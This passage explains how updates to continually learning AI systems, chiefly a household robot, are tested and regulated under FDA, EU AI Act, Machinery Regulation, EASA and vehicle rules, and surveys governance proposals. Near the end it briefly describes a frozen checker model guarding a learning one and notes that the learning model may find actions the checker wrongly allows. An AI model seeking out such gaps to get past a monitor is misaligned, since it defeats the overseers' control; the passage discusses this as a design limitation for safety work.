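The average rises by 6.6 points, but the candidate fails with 6% of glasses instead of 2%. A robot that puts away 20 glasses a day would fail with about eight a week instead of three, and would drop some of them. The average doesn't show this because laundry is four times as common as glasses, and a crumpled shirt counts as much as a broken glass. The company rejects the candidate and trains another with more of the old glass recordings.

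Because a small test could miss a drop in success, statisticians make the candidate prove that it is not much worse, in what they call a non-inferiority test. The candidate passes if

*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub> − 1.645 *s* > −*δ*

where *p*<sub>new</sub> and *p*<sub>old</sub> are the measured success rates, *s* is the standard error of their difference, and *δ* is the permitted loss, here 0.02. In other words, even a pessimistic estimate of the loss has to be under two points. If both versions really succeed with 98% of glasses, testers need about 600 trials of each to give the candidate an 80% chance of passing. With a one-point threshold, they need about 2,400.

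An 80% chance of passing each task's test also means that a harmless update fails any given test one time in five. A robot with 40 skills, none of them changed by the update, would almost never pass all 40 tests. The company therefore has to run many more trials or save its strictest thresholds for tasks where a failure could hurt someone.

The next candidate passes, and the company runs it beside the current version in shadow mode. The candidate receives the same camera images and produces movements, but the software records them instead of sending them to the motors. Engineers then look at where the two versions disagree, such as how tightly to grip a wet glass. This is safe, but it can't show how a job would have ended with the candidate in control. If the candidate would have reached to the left, the next image still shows what happened when the current version reached to the right. Shadow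 mode suits prediction models better. A hospital can record a new sepsis model's silent alerts for a month and compare them with what happened to the patients, although it won't find out how nurses would have responded.

After that, 100 randomly chosen homes get the candidate for a week, while another 100 keep the current version. Robots in separate homes don't compete for the same work, so the company can simply split the homes into two groups and doesn't have to alternate versions across whole regions, as Lyft did with its two algorithms. The 100 robots with the candidate handle about 14,000 glasses. If the current version breaks one in 1,000, the company can expect about 14 breakages, and it decides in advance to reinstall the old weights if there are 23 or more. A candidate that is just as safe would reach that limit by chance less than 2% of the time, and one that breaks twice as many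 glasses would reach it about 85% of the time. The week is too short to reveal much about rarer dangers. If nobody is hurt, the company can rule out only injury rates above about one in 4,700 glasses, by the 3/*n* rule.

If the candidate stays under the limit, it goes to 1,000 homes for a second week and then to all 10,000. If the update corrects an error that the fleet makes five times a week, the staged rollout will result in about nine more of those errors over the two weeks than updating every robot at once. For an urgent fault, the company can suspend the affected task until the rollout is complete.

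### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The company in this example sets its own thresholds, but makers of medical software often need a regulator's permission as well. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. A maker that wanted to retrain its model every month might face twelve reviews a year, which is a strong reason not to retrain it.

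A predetermined change control plan avoids most of those reviews. The maker describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and covers all three of the main routes to market. A plan has three parts:

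- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and the way users receive the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another

In the first part, for example, the maker of a sepsis model might propose to retrain it each year on a hospital's own records, without adding new inputs. In the second, the maker might promise to test each version on 5,000 patients whose records it had kept out of training, and to release the version only if it ranks patients at least as well as before and misses no more cases in any age group. In the third, the maker would have to consider how the model's alerts might distort the new records.

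The FDA accepted such a plan before the law changed. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for later modifications. This shows that the FDA will approve some changes in advance, but it doesn't show how well devices perform after years of such updates.

A plan can include automatic updates and allow versions to differ between hospitals. It can't permit unrestricted learning, because the maker has to describe each change specifically enough to test it. The guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). An unexpected disease like COVID-19 could easily require a change that isn't in the plan.

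### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also favours changes that the provider has planned. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that scores people's loan applications and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified at the start and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

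The Act therefore permits continual learning if the provider can describe beforehand what will change. How strict this condition is depends on how precise the description must be. A bank's supplier could write that its model "may adapt to new repayment data", which would cover almost any change, or it could list the inputs, the update schedule and a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants. The FDA reads a maker's plan before approving it. Under the AI Act, most providers of systems such as loan software assess themselves, so an outsider may not see a vague plan until something has gone wrong.

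Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that learn in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. A loan model, for instance, can reinforce its wrongful rejections if it keeps training only on the borrowers it accepted. A bank could reduce this risk by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would have rejected, though some of those loans would go bad.

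These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A company can keep selling new units of an old model without additional certification if the design is unchanged. The exemption spares companies from recertifying everything at once, but it also gives them a reason not to update. If retraining counts as a significant change, a company with an outdated model could avoid the new duties for years by not retraining it.

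The Omnibus also lists "AI systems that learn from their environment" as a separate category for outside assessment. Bodies that apply for permission to assess AI products will have to state whether they cover such systems.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers industrial robots. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP. The regulation excludes motor vehicles and most household appliances because other EU laws cover them. It may therefore not apply to a laundry robot for the home, though it would probably apply to the same robot in a laundromat.

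The strictest rules apply to safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example might be a camera system that stops a robot arm when somebody comes near and adjusts the stopping distance as it operates. According to a European Parliament summary, such systems need third-party certification. The assessment covers only the safety system, so a maker can avoid it by keeping that system conventional and limiting the robot's learning to tasks such as folding.

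The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, points out that the term could cover only models that learn after sale, or could also include the far more common models whose weights changed only during training. Under the broader reading, nearly every safety camera with a neural network would need an outside assessor. The narrower reading fits the everyday meaning better, and it would not leave frozen systems unregulated. Devices that detect people, for example, are also on a separate list with somewhat lighter procedures.

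Several other requirements limit what a machine may learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It must also keep a record of each version of safety software installed on it for five years, and data on the decisions of software safety systems for one year.

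The regulation defines a substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act does. An unplanned change counts only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs either new protective devices that require changes to its safety controls or extra measures for stability or strength. New model weights that made an arm slightly clumsier might not meet this test.

Under the Omnibus, machinery makers will follow this regulation instead of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must add to it equivalent requirements for high-risk AI, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission publishes them, makers won't know exactly what they must do before updating a learning machine.

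### Aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators have been stricter. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that covers models "frozen" at the time of approval, but not models that learn in operation. In the same paper, EASA said that it would at first keep machine learning out of the two most critical levels of aircraft equipment, because it did not yet have accepted ways to show that such systems were safe enough.

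EASA's formal proposal followed in November 2025. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article for the aviation training industry, the agency says that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Engineers may retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change process, while operators watch for declining performance in service. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) advised other authorities to ask how an applicant would detect drift after deployment.

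In June 2026, EASA released a further draft that covers reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Engineers can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval, so covering reinforcement learning need not mean allowing learning in flight. The ban on learning in operation has few drawbacks for now, because airlines can install tested updates during regular maintenance, when aircraft are already out of service, and passengers would gain little from an autopilot that improved during a flight.

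In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve a design or a software update before customers get it. The law applies mainly after release. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it, and must then notify owners and provide a free remedy, which can be new software, as in Waymo's recalls. In Europe, authorities approve types of vehicle before sale, and UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to work out whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, they need an extension of the approval before they send the update out.

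Recalls let companies update quickly, but somebody has to encounter the defect first. They also work best when cars run identical copies of the software. Waymo could identify which release contained its school bus fault and which cars were running it. If each car had been learning separately, some might have had the fault and others not, and Waymo would have had to test every car to decide which to recall.

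### Proposals for models that never stop changing

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that this problem extends to any rule that treats a model as a finished product. If models change with use, there could be at least as many models as users. Laws that select models by the computing power used to train them would also become less reliable, because a model could gain abilities after that training ended. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists four possible responses and says that none is fully developed, although engineers have tried parts of each.

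**Limits on drift.** A regulator could let a model learn until its behaviour had moved a set distance from the tested version, and then require new tests. Distance between the weights is a poor measure, since a small change in a sensitive direction can do more damage than a large one elsewhere. It makes more sense to give both versions the same situations and compare their responses. Suppose the tested version responds harmfully to a certain kind of request with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, and the current one with probability *p*. A standard measure of the distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

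*D* = *p*<sub>0</sub> ln(*p*<sub>0</sub>/*p*) + (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) ln((1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *p*))

With a limit of *D* = 0.02, a response that the tested version gave half the time could rise only to about 60%. But a harmful response that it gave 0.1% of the time could rise to 2.4%, a 24-fold increase. A single limit on overall drift can therefore hide a serious loss, just as the robot's average success rate did. A regulator would need separate, much tighter limits for dangerous behaviour.

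Developers already use similar limits in training. One example is dark experience replay, which preserved most refusals in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues. Comparing two networks on a few thousand stored situations takes little computing power. The larger drawback is that the system learns less, because a limit that stops bad changes will also stop some good ones.

**Logs of what the model learned.** Investigators could use a record of every update to find out when a fault appeared and which experience came before it. The Machinery Regulation's record-keeping rules require a limited version of this. A copy of a robot model with 2.7 billion weights takes up about 5.4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so nightly copies would fill about two terabytes a year for each robot. If the robot trained only a small add-on of 100 million weights, nightly copies of the add-on would fill about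 73 gigabytes a year.

The recorded experiences take up far more space than the weights. The phone-packing recordings took 1.6 gigabytes per attempt. At that rate, a robot that did 100 jobs a day would produce 160 gigabytes daily, much of it video of somebody's home. Wilf-Townsend warns that individual monitoring could raise serious privacy concerns. A log also records what a model trained on but not how the training affected it, so an investigator would still have to test the saved copies to find the one where the behaviour changed.

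Logs might help courts decide who is responsible. In an example from Wilf-Townsend, a developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate, a software company adapts the model for insurance, and the model then learns to discriminate illegally from an insurance agent's everyday use. The agent didn't intend the change and probably couldn't have noticed it. The developer knows most about such risks but no longer controls the model. A log could show when the discrimination began, but lawmakers would still have to decide which of the three should pay.

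One proposal is to **separate the fixed parts of a system from the parts that learn**, so that testers can concentrate on the small part that changes. Engineers have tried this more than the other proposals. Physical Intelligence's RL tokens, which leave the large model frozen, are one example, and speed limits written in ordinary code are another.

The separation is harder to achieve for judgement. In today's language models, the tendency to refuse harmful requests is spread through the same weights as everything else, and the Initiative points out that nothing protects it from further training. A developer could add a second, frozen model that checks each action and can block it. But the developer would then have to run two models, and the checker's information about dangers will become outdated. The learning model may also find actions that the checker wrongly allows.

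Under **continuous certification**, a regulator would monitor a model throughout its use instead of approving it once. The Initiative suggests that evaluation reports could state how long their findings remain valid. EASA's proposal requires monitoring in service, as continuous certification would, but the monitored model is fixed. For full continuous certification, regulators would need permanent access to companies' systems and enough staff to respond when a result looked wrong.

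The time needed to test an update depends mostly on whether all the robots run the same weights. If a trial with a glass takes two minutes, 600 trials take 20 hours. When all 10,000 robots share one set of weights, 20 of them can finish the test in an hour, so even a daily update is practical. If each robot learned separately every night, each would have to spend 20 hours of the following day putting away test glasses, and its other skills would still need to be checked.

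Interpretability tools might eventually reduce the work involved. The Initiative suggests that researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, then check that they were still there after every batch of updates. This could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a network at one moment, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to track a feature as training changes it.
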